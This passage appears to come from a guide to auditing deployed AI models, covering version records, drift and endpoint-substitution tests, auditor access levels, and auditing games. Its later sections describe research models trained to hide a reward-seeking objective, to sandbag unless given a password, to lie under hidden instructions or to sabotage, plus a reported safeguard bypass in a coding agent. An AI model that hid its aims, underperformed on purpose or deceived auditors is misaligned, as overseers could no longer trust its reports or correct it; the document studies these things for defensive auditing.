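The auditor's next job is to record the product exactly enough that somebody else could look for the same one. tairc, in *Version Drift*, a newsletter article, sets out a long list of items for such a record. The core of it, with some additions, is this:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact identifier, whether it is a snapshot or an alias, and any version name that the API returns with the answer |
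| Date | Start and end of each batch of requests, with the time zone |
| Region | The account's country, the cloud provider and, where the customer can choose it, the data-centre region |
| Product | API, website, app or coding tool, with the version number of any installed software |
| Instructions | The full text of the auditor's own system instructions, and a note that the provider may add hidden ones |
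| Effort | The label of the setting and the amount of reasoning the model actually used |
| Tools and filters | Search, code execution, safety filters, and what happens to a blocked request |
| Scoring | The scoring code and, if another AI model grades the answers, that model's version |

Scoring is on the list because a score can change when only the auditor's software has changed. Region is on the list because providers may spread requests over different hardware and software, which can alter the answers even when the model is the same, as Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*.

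Even careful studies can leave gaps in their records of which version they tested. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of how a model's persona shifts in long coding sessions, lists each model's API identifier, provider and collection dates, such as April 11 to 22 for `claude-sonnet-4-6`. That is more than most studies report, but the individual answers in its main batch were not time-stamped. If a provider had changed something halfway through, nobody could now separate the answers from before and after. Time-stamping takes little effort if the auditor sets it up on the first day.

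Auditors should save the system card as well as the launch page. On June 25, Anthropic changed the executive summary of the Fable card to describe alignment risk as "very low" instead of "low", to match a later section. An auditor still testing the June 9 wording would have been checking a claim that was no longer in the card.

### When the label misleads

The GPT-5 router picked a model for each ChatGPT question, so a test of "GPT-5 in ChatGPT" measured a mixture of models. Fortune (2025) lists five variants from the GPT-5 system card, including small versions of both the quick and the slow model. SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability* reported that a request could also end up with an older and less safe model. If the slow model gets 95% of some set of questions right and the quick one 80%, users see 90% accuracy when the router sends two thirds of the questions to the slow model, and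 85% when it sends one third. The product can therefore get worse without either model changing. An auditor who wants a finding about a model should use the API and name the variant. To learn what the public gets, the auditor should use the app and describe the result as a finding about the mixture on that date.

As first published, Fable 5's system card described a safeguard against requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Fable would still answer these requests, but less well, and Anthropic stated that the safeguard would not be visible to the user (original wording preserved in Willison, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the methods, which included altering the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activations. It also quotes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03%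 of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Researchers who read the card objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Anthropic apologized the day after the launch and promised to make the safeguard visible, and by June 11 it had rewritten the card. In the apps, flagged requests now go openly to an Opus model. The API blocks them by default and returns a reason, although developers can opt in to automatic fallback. An auditor using the API therefore has to decide beforehand whether a blocked request counts as a wrong answer.

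A random sample of ordinary requests would almost certainly have missed this. At 0.03% of traffic, 690 random prompts have about a 19% chance of including even one affected request, and a 95% chance takes around 10,000 prompts. Even if the sample had included one, the weakened answer would have looked like an ordinary mediocre one. An auditor who concentrated on the restricted subject could have found the effect, but would probably have wrongly concluded that Fable was bad at AI engineering. The public found out because Anthropic had disclosed the policy, though deep in the document. This is a reason to read the whole card before designing any test.

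Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows that the software around a model can change faster than an audit can finish. Researchers at Backslash Security read its update logs from April to early June 2026 and found more than 30 security fixes that Anthropic had listed there but not otherwise publicized, according to CyberScoop's *AI’s constant patching treadmill can be a security problem* (2026). One fixed a flaw that let a command to erase an entire codebase bypass the safeguards if it included an extra backslash. Another stopped the program from leaking users' login credentials. Backslash credits Anthropic with patching quickly and documenting more than its competitors.

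Anthropic shipped 16 versions of Claude Code in the first half of June, about one a day, so a two-week audit with automatic updates switched on would have covered more than a dozen versions. Freezing the version avoids this, but the audit then describes software that most users have already left. Some companies stay on old versions because they wait a week or more before upgrading or work in regulated environments, and the frozen result is the relevant one for them. A sensible auditor would freeze one version for the main tests and repeat any serious finding on the newest version before publishing.

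### Fixed identifiers and changing behaviour

Testing a snapshot avoids the worst of this, but its behaviour may still change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a Claude model's answers in June and August under one identifier, the most specific that Anthropic offered for it. One component of the bias under study halved while a closely related one did not change, and the model began refusing two questions it used to answer. The model thought before answering on 59% of runs in June, but on every run in the set-up the researchers used to recover the earlier behaviour. They recommend recording dates and a few fixed reference questions along with the model's name.

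*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found a bigger shift in GPT-5, accessed under the same API name. In mid-August 2025, soon after launch, harmful behaviours in long conversations outnumbered positive ones by about ten to one. By early October the ratio had reversed. Different people ran the two rounds, which would normally be a serious weakness, but GPT-4o gave roughly the same results both times, so a difference in procedure is unlikely to explain the shift.

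Other reports of changed snapshots deserve more suspicion. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used the dated snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` to judge other AI agents and measured how strongly its preferences carried over to them. The effect was large in all eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the test software could just as easily produce eight exact zeros, and a large statistical effect doesn't help tell the two apart.

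### A fixed panel, and how large it must be

The oldest way to detect drift, a change over time in how a service behaves under the same name, is to ask the same questions again. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of the same 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. But all the numbers were prime, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student at Princeton, suggested that the model had never tested for primes and had only switched its usual answer from "yes" to "no". If half the numbers had been composite, a model that always said "yes" and one that always said "no" would both have scored 50%. A panel of test questions therefore needs to include some on which a change of habit and a change of ability produce different scores.

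It also needs enough questions. Suppose a model used to get 90% of answers right and the auditor wants to detect a fall to 85%. The usual conventions allow a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing a fall that is real. The number of prompts per version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 683

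The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, counting changes in either direction, and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The second bracket adds the variances of the two scores, and the divisor is the square of the difference to be detected. A slightly fuller formula gives 686, so 690 prompts per version, or 1,380 requests in all, is a reasonable target. An auditor with 100 prompts per version would detect the same fall about one time in five. Halving the difference requires almost four times as many prompts, so detecting a fall from 90% to 87.5% takes about 2,500 per version.

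The formula assumes independent prompts. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote 30 questions on a topic and six paraphrases of each, but counted them as 30 independent units because answers to paraphrases tend to agree. By that rule, 690 prompts made from 115 questions are much weaker evidence than 690 different questions. Asking both versions the same questions and comparing their answers pair by pair can reduce the number of prompts needed, to about 280 if only 9% of the answers change between right and wrong.

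Kaplan also borrows practices from laboratory measurement. An auditor first compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference, to measure how much the scores vary by chance. The auditor then introduces changes of known size to find the smallest one the panel can detect. If the panel detects no change, the auditor reports how large a change it could have missed.

The most useful result for auditors is that the effort setting can determine whether a fault shows. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, a model trained on up to 75% harmful advice behaved like one trained only on correct advice, and the damage showed only at 90%. With reasoning off, the same model got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. The study used two small open models with deliberately induced faults, so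 the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial systems. Still, the result is a good reason to run the panel with and without reasoning wherever the product lets users choose.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports on a panel in which several chatbots answered the same political questions twice a day in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. Every model's answers differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. After 25 days, the answers of four model set-ups had moved by 0.46 to 0.62 points. On any one day, those set-ups differed from the other models by 0.67 to 0.88 points. The news was changing quickly in those weeks, so some of the movement may be a response to events. Without the second daily run, the researchers couldn't have distinguished the movement from ordinary variation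 between runs.

### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

A panel shows whether performance on chosen tasks has changed. A different kind of test asks whether two endpoints (addresses to which programs send requests) serve the same model at all. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. The auditor collects N answers from a reference P, such as the published weights of an open model, and N from the service Q, using the same prompts and settings. The null hypothesis is that P and Q produce the same distribution of answers. The statistic is an estimate of the "maximum mean discrepancy":

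M = [Σ k(z, z′) within P + Σ k(z, z′) within Q] ÷ N(N − 1) − 2 × [Σ k(z, z′) between P and Q] ÷ N²

Here z and z′ are each a prompt paired with an answer. The similarity k is zero if the prompts differ. Otherwise, it is the number of positions at which the two answers have the same token (word-piece). If answers from the same source agree at 60% of positions and answers from different sources also agree at 60%, M is 0.60 + 0.60 − 1.20 = 0. If answers from different sources agree at only 55%, M is 0.10.

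To judge whether a value of M is too large to be chance, the auditor pools all the answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates M each time. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an M at least as large as the original. The test requires independent answers, identical prompts and settings on both sides, and a trustworthy reference. It can also miss differences that don't affect how often tokens match by position. For closed models such as GPT-6, no outsider has the weights, so the only reference is the same service at an earlier date. Comparing the two can show a change, but can't show that the service ever matched the system card.

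In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as compressed weights and further training. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. They found that 11 differed from the published weights, including all of Perplexity's, while all of Together's passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, is a co-founder of Together. The code and data are public.

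An honest provider can fail a test because it uses different default settings, adds its own instructions or penalizes repetition, usually without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for this. It first adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers together, then counts individual answers that remain very unlikely for the advertised model. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. When a provider secretly answered 10% of requests with another model, the test detected this with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 scenarios. In the same conditions, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test detected nothing, because calibrating it to tolerate honest variation left it too insensitive.

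*API-TAIL* caught none of the 10% substitutions in one scenario, where the developer's platform served the previous release of the same model with default settings. It also needs the advertised model's weights, so it can't be used on the most popular commercial models. For AI agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model calls instead of what it writes, partly because tests on text can wrongly flag an honest provider. It detected a difference in all 630 pairs of different models, but that result doesn't measure its false-alarm rate.

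### Tracking output probabilities

Both approaches are too expensive to run every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper signal in the probabilities from which a model draws each token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these on request. The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records those logarithms. After several repetitions at two different times, it computes

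S = (1/n) × Σ |ā₁ − ā₂|

where ā₁ and ā₂ are a token's average log probability at the first and second time, and the sum covers all n tokens observed. Reshuffling the answers gives a p-value, as before. The method assumes that real changes to a model affect its very first token. This is plausible because training usually alters all the weights, but a provider could shorten long answers without leaving any trace there.

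On a set of 290 slightly altered open models, the method distinguished altered models from originals with a score of 0.915, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An algebra quiz scored 0.878 and Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents with the method and $332 with the quiz. However, only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, return the probabilities the method needs.

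Chauvin and colleagues then tested 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. At the usual 5% level, hourly testing of one unchanged endpoint would produce about 438 false alarms a year, so they counted only jumps of at least twelve standard deviations above the endpoint's normal variation. They still found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in 19 OpenAI endpoints. At that rate, 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, a three-month audit would have roughly a one-in-five chance of the endpoint changing partway through. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details, and two others never answered.

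The same group later removed the need for probabilities in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). Their method uses "border inputs", prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. With the randomness setting at zero, the model returns sometimes one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change in the weights usually makes one of them win every time. The auditor samples the prompt again later and checks whether both tokens still appear. Three samples from one prompt are too few, because an unchanged model will give the same token three times in a quarter of cases. Chauvin and colleagues combined five prompts and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, they found eight such changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company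 had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one with twice as many parameters.

None of these methods identifies the cause of a change. Leshin and colleagues run a similar monitor every few hours, with a fixed set of prompts and a statistical rule that accumulates evidence across checks. In December 2025 it flagged the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. Users of the service might care about that, but the model was the same. A detected shift is also weak evidence about quality. In Gao and colleagues' data, the size of the discrepancy explained only about 39% of the variation in differences in coding accuracy.

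A cheap monitor is therefore best used to decide when to rerun the 690-prompt panel. The auditor runs the monitor daily and, when it detects a change, reruns the panel to find out whether the change matters for the claim. This works only if the auditor ran the panel on the original version and saved the raw answers, because that version may no longer be available. According to trackers cited in *When the Model Retires* (2026), models typically last 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026 with 60 to 114 days' notice, less time than some audits take.

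## How much access, data and computing power an auditor needs

An ordinary API account is enough to run a panel of test questions, but the cheapest drift monitor needs output probabilities. Comparing an endpoint with a published model usually requires that model's weights. Auditors therefore ask companies for more access, and companies resist because access can expose trade secrets and private information. Auditors can also run short of queries, computing power or time. Having more of these can sometimes make up for not seeing inside a model, but in other cases no amount is enough.

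### The ladder of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sees only what the model writes. Grey-box access adds partial views, such as output probabilities, and white-box access gives a full view of the model's internals. Each level breaks down into smaller steps with their own uses and risks.

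An auditor with access only to the public product can test the model as users encounter it, with its filters and hidden instructions in place. This adds little risk for the developer, since anyone can already open an account. But safeguards can hide what the model could do without them, and usage limits may stop the auditor from collecting enough answers for a sound result.

The API lets an auditor choose a model snapshot and its settings and send thousands of requests, so it suits questions about how often a model does something. Developers worry about even this level of access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite research in which outsiders used an API to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data, jailbreak it, or train another model on its answers.

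Output probabilities help an auditor measure rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular one-word answer once in 10,000 tries. An auditor who can only collect answers needs about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the API reports that word's probability, the auditor can learn how rare the answer is from one request. The risk for the developer is that an evaluator could also use these probabilities to infer details of the model's architecture, such as the size of its layers.

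Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps that users may see only in summary. The full text can help an evaluator tell whether a model failed a task because it was unable to do it or because it refused. The main risk to the developer in sharing the full text is that a rival could train its own model on it.

A "helpful-only" version of a model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, shows roughly how dangerous the model could be if its safeguards failed. It is also the version a dishonest evaluator could most easily misuse, for example to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues count access to this version and to the raw reasoning as black-box access, because the evaluator still sees only text. "Black-box" in an audit report may therefore mean an ordinary customer's account or a privileged arrangement with the company, and a reader needs to check which.

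Activations are the numbers a model computes between reading a question and answering it. They can contain information that doesn't appear in the model's written output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool for reading them, in which one copy of a model puts an activation into words and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from those words. On 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, the tool found signs that Claude recognised it was being tested, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. An auditor who reads only the answers would miss most of these signs.

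Full access to activations and gradients (the signals that adjust a model during training) might let somebody reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights, which are the company's most valuable secret. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators work on the company's premises, or through an interface that keeps the weights on its servers. Evaluators may also want to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), because this can bring out abilities that prompts don't. The developer then risks the evaluators' examples and methods leaking and helping somebody else remove the safeguards.

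An auditor with access to the training data can determine whether a model saw a benchmark's answers. OpenAI showed from outputs alone that SWE-bench Verified was contaminated, because the models reproduced the fixes, but a model that doesn't reproduce them may still have trained on them. A cautious company might tell the auditor only which topics it left out of the data, while a more open one might let the auditor search the data under supervision. Sharing this information could reveal to competitors how the company selects and cleans its data, which is a large part of its expertise.

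Logs show what a system did in real use, and staff can explain the company's decisions. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see governance records and how computing power is allocated, and to interview employees. However, logs may contain users' private conversations, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) write in *Can AI be Auditable?* that AI developers often treat documentation as time-consuming and optional, so the records an auditor needs may not exist.

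An evaluator can have a higher level of access without the lower ones. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in saw internal material at OpenAI's offices, but according to Goyal and colleagues, they could not query the main model involved and were limited to seven questions agreed beforehand.

How much an evaluator can do also depends on time. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with one to three weeks mostly reuse existing tests and find the obvious faults. Anthropic gave outside evaluators about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and again with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor working after release can take longer, unless the company retires the model first.

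### Measuring what each resource is worth

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how far access, data and computing power can replace one another. Their framework has seven steps:

1. Choose an audit task and the quantity ψ that the auditor wants to know, such as the gap between a model's average decisions for two groups of people.
2. Choose a measure m of how well the auditor does.
3. Design a probe, a small neural network h that turns the information S the auditor has collected into an estimate, ψ̂ = h(S). Train it on examples with known answers and test it on others.
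4. List the resources, r = (r₁, …, rₖ), and the amounts of each to try.
5. Train and score the probe at every combination of those amounts.
6. Repeat this with different probe designs, and keep the best score for each combination, P(r).
7. Draw level curves, which connect the combinations that have the same P(r).

A level curve joins combinations of resources that give equally good audits. If one curve passes through both "much access, little data" and "little access, much data", an auditor can substitute one for the other without doing a worse audit. If the curves run parallel to the axis for one resource, more of that resource doesn't help. Another method might do better with the same resources, so P(r) is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

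Goyal and colleagues varied three resources: access, data and computing power. Access started with the model's final output, then added its numerical scores or probabilities, then its hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output), beginning with the one nearest the output. Data meant the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power meant the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. Drawing curves of how results change with these resources requires knowing the right answers and having every level of access, so the curves are a tool for researchers. An auditor in the field would use the published results to decide what to ask a company for.

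### The fairness gap

The first task was to estimate the demographic parity gap of a classifier f, a model that sorts cases into yes and no:

Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|

Here A marks which of two groups a person belongs to, and E is the average. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, some with a reward for large gaps and some with a penalty for them. They trained the probe on 1,155 of these classifiers and tested it on 253 others.

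A larger probe cut the average error in the estimated gap by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Adding access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the yes-or-no answers alone gave quite accurate estimates, and further access barely helped.

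Sampling error explains most of this. If an auditor just counts answers, with half the queries from each group and a yes rate near 50%, the standard error of the gap is 0.50 with 4 queries, 0.10 with 100 and 0.01 with about 10,000. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who wants a more precise estimate needs only more outputs.

### Manipulated answers

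In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. For example, an auditor of a lending model asks about one applicant and gets the decision on a similar applicant whom the model treated differently. Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small classifiers. To make the substitution hard to spot, they chose the nearest input that got the opposite decision from the model with similar confidence.

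The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect detection gives 1. With only the yes-or-no decision, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however much data or computing power it had. The numerical score behind the decision added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing and the first layer added 0.05.

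Those gains bring the average to about 0.69, which is still weak detection, although the average includes probes trained on a single query per model. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the final decision. Larger probes rarely helped. The first hidden layer was useful, probably because it is closest to the input and keeps information about the real query that later layers lose.

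No amount of data can replace access when an auditor is checking whether a company has swapped answers. An auditor who sees only decisions would waste money by buying more queries.

### Lie detection in language models

The third task used four real language models with public weights: Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). The probes were trained on conversations from Liars' Bench, a collection of replies labelled as honest or as lies. In each conversation, the user asks whether a statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and answers wrongly about a statement it otherwise gets right. The probes received the question and reply but not the instructions.

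| What the probe had | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Increasing the data thirtyfold, from 100 to 3,000 transcripts, nearly made up for the missing hidden layer. It added about 0.17 without access to hidden layers and about 0.06 with access. Nearly all the benefit of access came from the hidden layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

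The four models differed a good deal in how much access helped, though a company could reasonably take this result as an argument for offering auditors only one layer. From the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. Mistral kept gaining from deeper layers, although more data could make up for not having them. An access rule based on Llama or Qwen would have been wrong for Mistral.

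Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, such as a model denying that it knows something when the user has stated a harmful purpose. With maximum data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under similar pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

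More training data made these transfers slightly worse, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average when the probe had access to hidden layers. For some kinds of lie, more access also made them worse. The probes had probably learned features of one situation, perhaps including traces of the instruction to lie, rather than of lying in general. An auditor rarely knows beforehand what kind of lie to look for, so the 0.67 is the better guide to how such a probe would perform in practice.

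### How far these results carry

Based on the layer sizes that Goyal and colleagues give, each small classifier in the first two tasks has 865 parameters. Their largest probe for the fairness task had 200,000, so the auditor's tool could be more than 200 times the size of the model under audit. A commercial language model, by contrast, is many millions of times larger than the auditor's tool.

The fairness result should still carry over reasonably well, because the argument about averages doesn't depend on model size. But the auditor of a chatbot must turn free text into something countable, such as whether the model recommends an applicant for interview, and do so the same way for both groups. The auditor also wouldn't have 1,155 similar models with known gaps to train a probe on, and may have to count answers directly, which takes more queries.

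The result on manipulation is less likely to hold for chatbots. A yes or no contains almost no information about the question that produced it, but a chatbot's paragraph about one applicant would look odd as an answer about another. A developer trying to mislead a chatbot's auditor would more likely serve a better-behaved version of the model to the auditor's account. Detecting this means comparing two endpoints, and text and a trustworthy reference may be enough for that. The company also supplies any activations, which would help only if they came from the model in public use.

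The results may also be somewhat inflated. Goyal and colleagues ran each combination 64 times, and their level curves show the best run on the test data. Picking the best of many noisy runs overstates typical performance, as it did for companies that entered several variants on LMArena. The ranking of resources by importance is probably more reliable than the exact position of a curve. The study also left out training data, logs, documents and the length of the audit, which Goyal and colleagues suggest as further axes.

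### The auditing game

The best-known evidence for deep access is an auditing game that Anthropic researchers ran in 2025. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to seek high scores from the software that rates answers during training, and to conceal this objective. The objective produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The fourth had only the API and failed.

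One team's failure with API access is weak evidence that such access is insufficient, because a more skilled or luckier team might have succeeded with it. The teams that succeeded had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

Human teams can play the game only once, because they then know the answer, but AI agents can play it repeatedly. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent solved the same game 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and for searching its training data were key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so success rates may be lower on a new game.

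In a real audit, the revealing documents may be too rare to find or may not exist. Anthropic therefore repeated the game in 2026 without giving the agents access to the training data. Agents with a tool that puts activations into words found the hidden objective 12 to 15% of the time. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading the model's internals. Anthropic, which built the tool, warns that the game is a toy model. Activations can therefore reveal a hidden objective without the training data, though most attempts failed.

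### Later tests of what access adds

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted results that didn't depend on one model, so they trained each of 14 hidden behaviours into a language model in four ways, which gave 56 models. One of the behaviours was secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, had 16 attempts to identify each model's hidden behaviour with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses per attempt.

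With ordinary chat, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. In this method, a second AI wrote varied opening passages, and the model under audit continued them as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. Tools that read or altered activations did worse. One of them, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3% because the model confessed to faults it didn't have.

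An ordinary customer may not be able to use the best-performing tool, even though it is black-box. Companies that sell closed chat models often add the conversation format themselves, so the customer can't make the model continue plain text. Companies could allow this without revealing activations or weights. But the method works best on models that learned their behaviour from documents, probably because it makes them write text similar to those documents, and a company with confidential training data might object to that.

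On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and then had the strictest training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The investigator also used its tools poorly, and in two thirds of the attempts where it could have the model continue plain text, it never tried. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger one might get more out of activations. For now, their results are a good reason to work on varied prompts before negotiating for access to a model's internals.

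Reading activations can also take a lot of computing power, though the small probes in Goyal and colleagues' experiments did not. Anthropic's tool writes hundreds of tokens (words or word-pieces) for every activation. At 300 tokens each, explaining a 10,000-token transcript would take three million tokens, and the auditor would first have to train two copies of the model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that every measure improved early in training, but that extended training could make some auditing results worse.

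For some questions, extra resources do not improve the answer. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents predict how a model's behaviour would change after an edit to the prompt. Agents with activation-reading tools predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript. An auditor with API access could make the edit and observe the change directly.

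### When a model hides its ability

Fine-tuning a model can help an auditor more than seeing its internals when the question is whether the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which one team prepared five models. Two performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models.

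The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and analysing activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. Activation analysis correctly flagged one underperformer across many tests, but also produced false alarms.

The auditors then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and found the underperformer they had missed. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 they would get by tossing a coin. But training on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in both underperformers. Since this training sometimes improved the harmless models too, it is better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. An auditor who wants to know what a model can do only needs to remove the sandbagging.

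Models that hide their ability for reasons of their own may resist this more than models with a password. The password models were also all versions of Llama 3.3, and there was only one team of auditors, so the experiment can't establish a general success rate for such audits.

Auditors do much better when the model doesn't try to hide its behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and cleared both harmless ones. The audit used Anthropic's own pre-release auditing methods, so the result doesn't show what an outsider with an API key would have found.

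### Matching the question to the access

The table lists the least access with which an auditor could find a fault. Ruling the fault out usually takes more.

| Audit question | Least access | What still limits the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What do ordinary users get? | Public product | Usage limits; the version may change |
| Does a published score hold up? | API with a fixed snapshot | Whether the developer disclosed its harness and settings |
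| Does the model treat two groups differently? | API | Number of queries: about 10,000 for a standard error of 0.01 |
| How likely is a rare answer? | API; output probabilities make it far cheaper | Many APIs don't return probabilities |
| Did the developer swap a yes-or-no answer? | Numerical scores, and preferably hidden layers | Evidence only from small classifiers; the company supplies the data |
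| Is a reply a lie of a known kind? | Reply text; one hidden layer for high accuracy | Needs labelled examples, and fails on other kinds of lie |
| What could the model do without safeguards? | Helpful-only version | Elicitation and time |
| Is the model hiding ability? | Fine-tuning with correct examples | Harmless models may improve too |
| Does the model have a hidden aim? | Chat for obvious cases; plain-text continuation, activations or training data for others | No method is reliable if the model conceals it well |
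| Did the model train on the test answers? | API, if the model recites them; otherwise training data | The company's records of its data |
| Why did an incident happen? | Logs, staff and the model itself | Whether anybody kept the logs |

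## Agreements and laws that give auditors access and the right to publish

An auditor who needs more access than an ordinary account provides has to get it from the company or through a law. A company that agrees will usually want a contract, which often limits what the auditor can publish. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the public rarely saw these contracts, and that developers could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that used non-public information. Several companies and evaluators have since published some of their terms, so readers can often find out who set an audit's scope, who paid for it, and who could remove or delay its findings.

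### Testing without the company

Researchers who test a public product from an ordinary account choose their own questions and cover their own costs, usually from grants or a testing firm's revenue. The company has no right to remove or delay anything they write. It also gets no warning of the test, which can affect the result. Singh and colleagues could measure the noise in LMArena's scores only because they did not tell the site that their two Aya models were identical.

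The company controls the researcher's account. Terms of service commonly forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, and a red-teaming study can look just like an attack to the company. If the company closes the account halfway through, the researcher may lose the study, and may not have time to start again if the model is close to retirement.

### Testing under a confidentiality agreement

Testers who want to examine a model before launch, or a version without its usual safeguards, sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts. They allow testers to publish their work for research purposes if the use isn't commercial, the text reveals no confidential information, and OpenAI approves it in writing beforehand. Confidential information includes the terms of the contract, the tester's own work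 product, and anything a non-public model writes.

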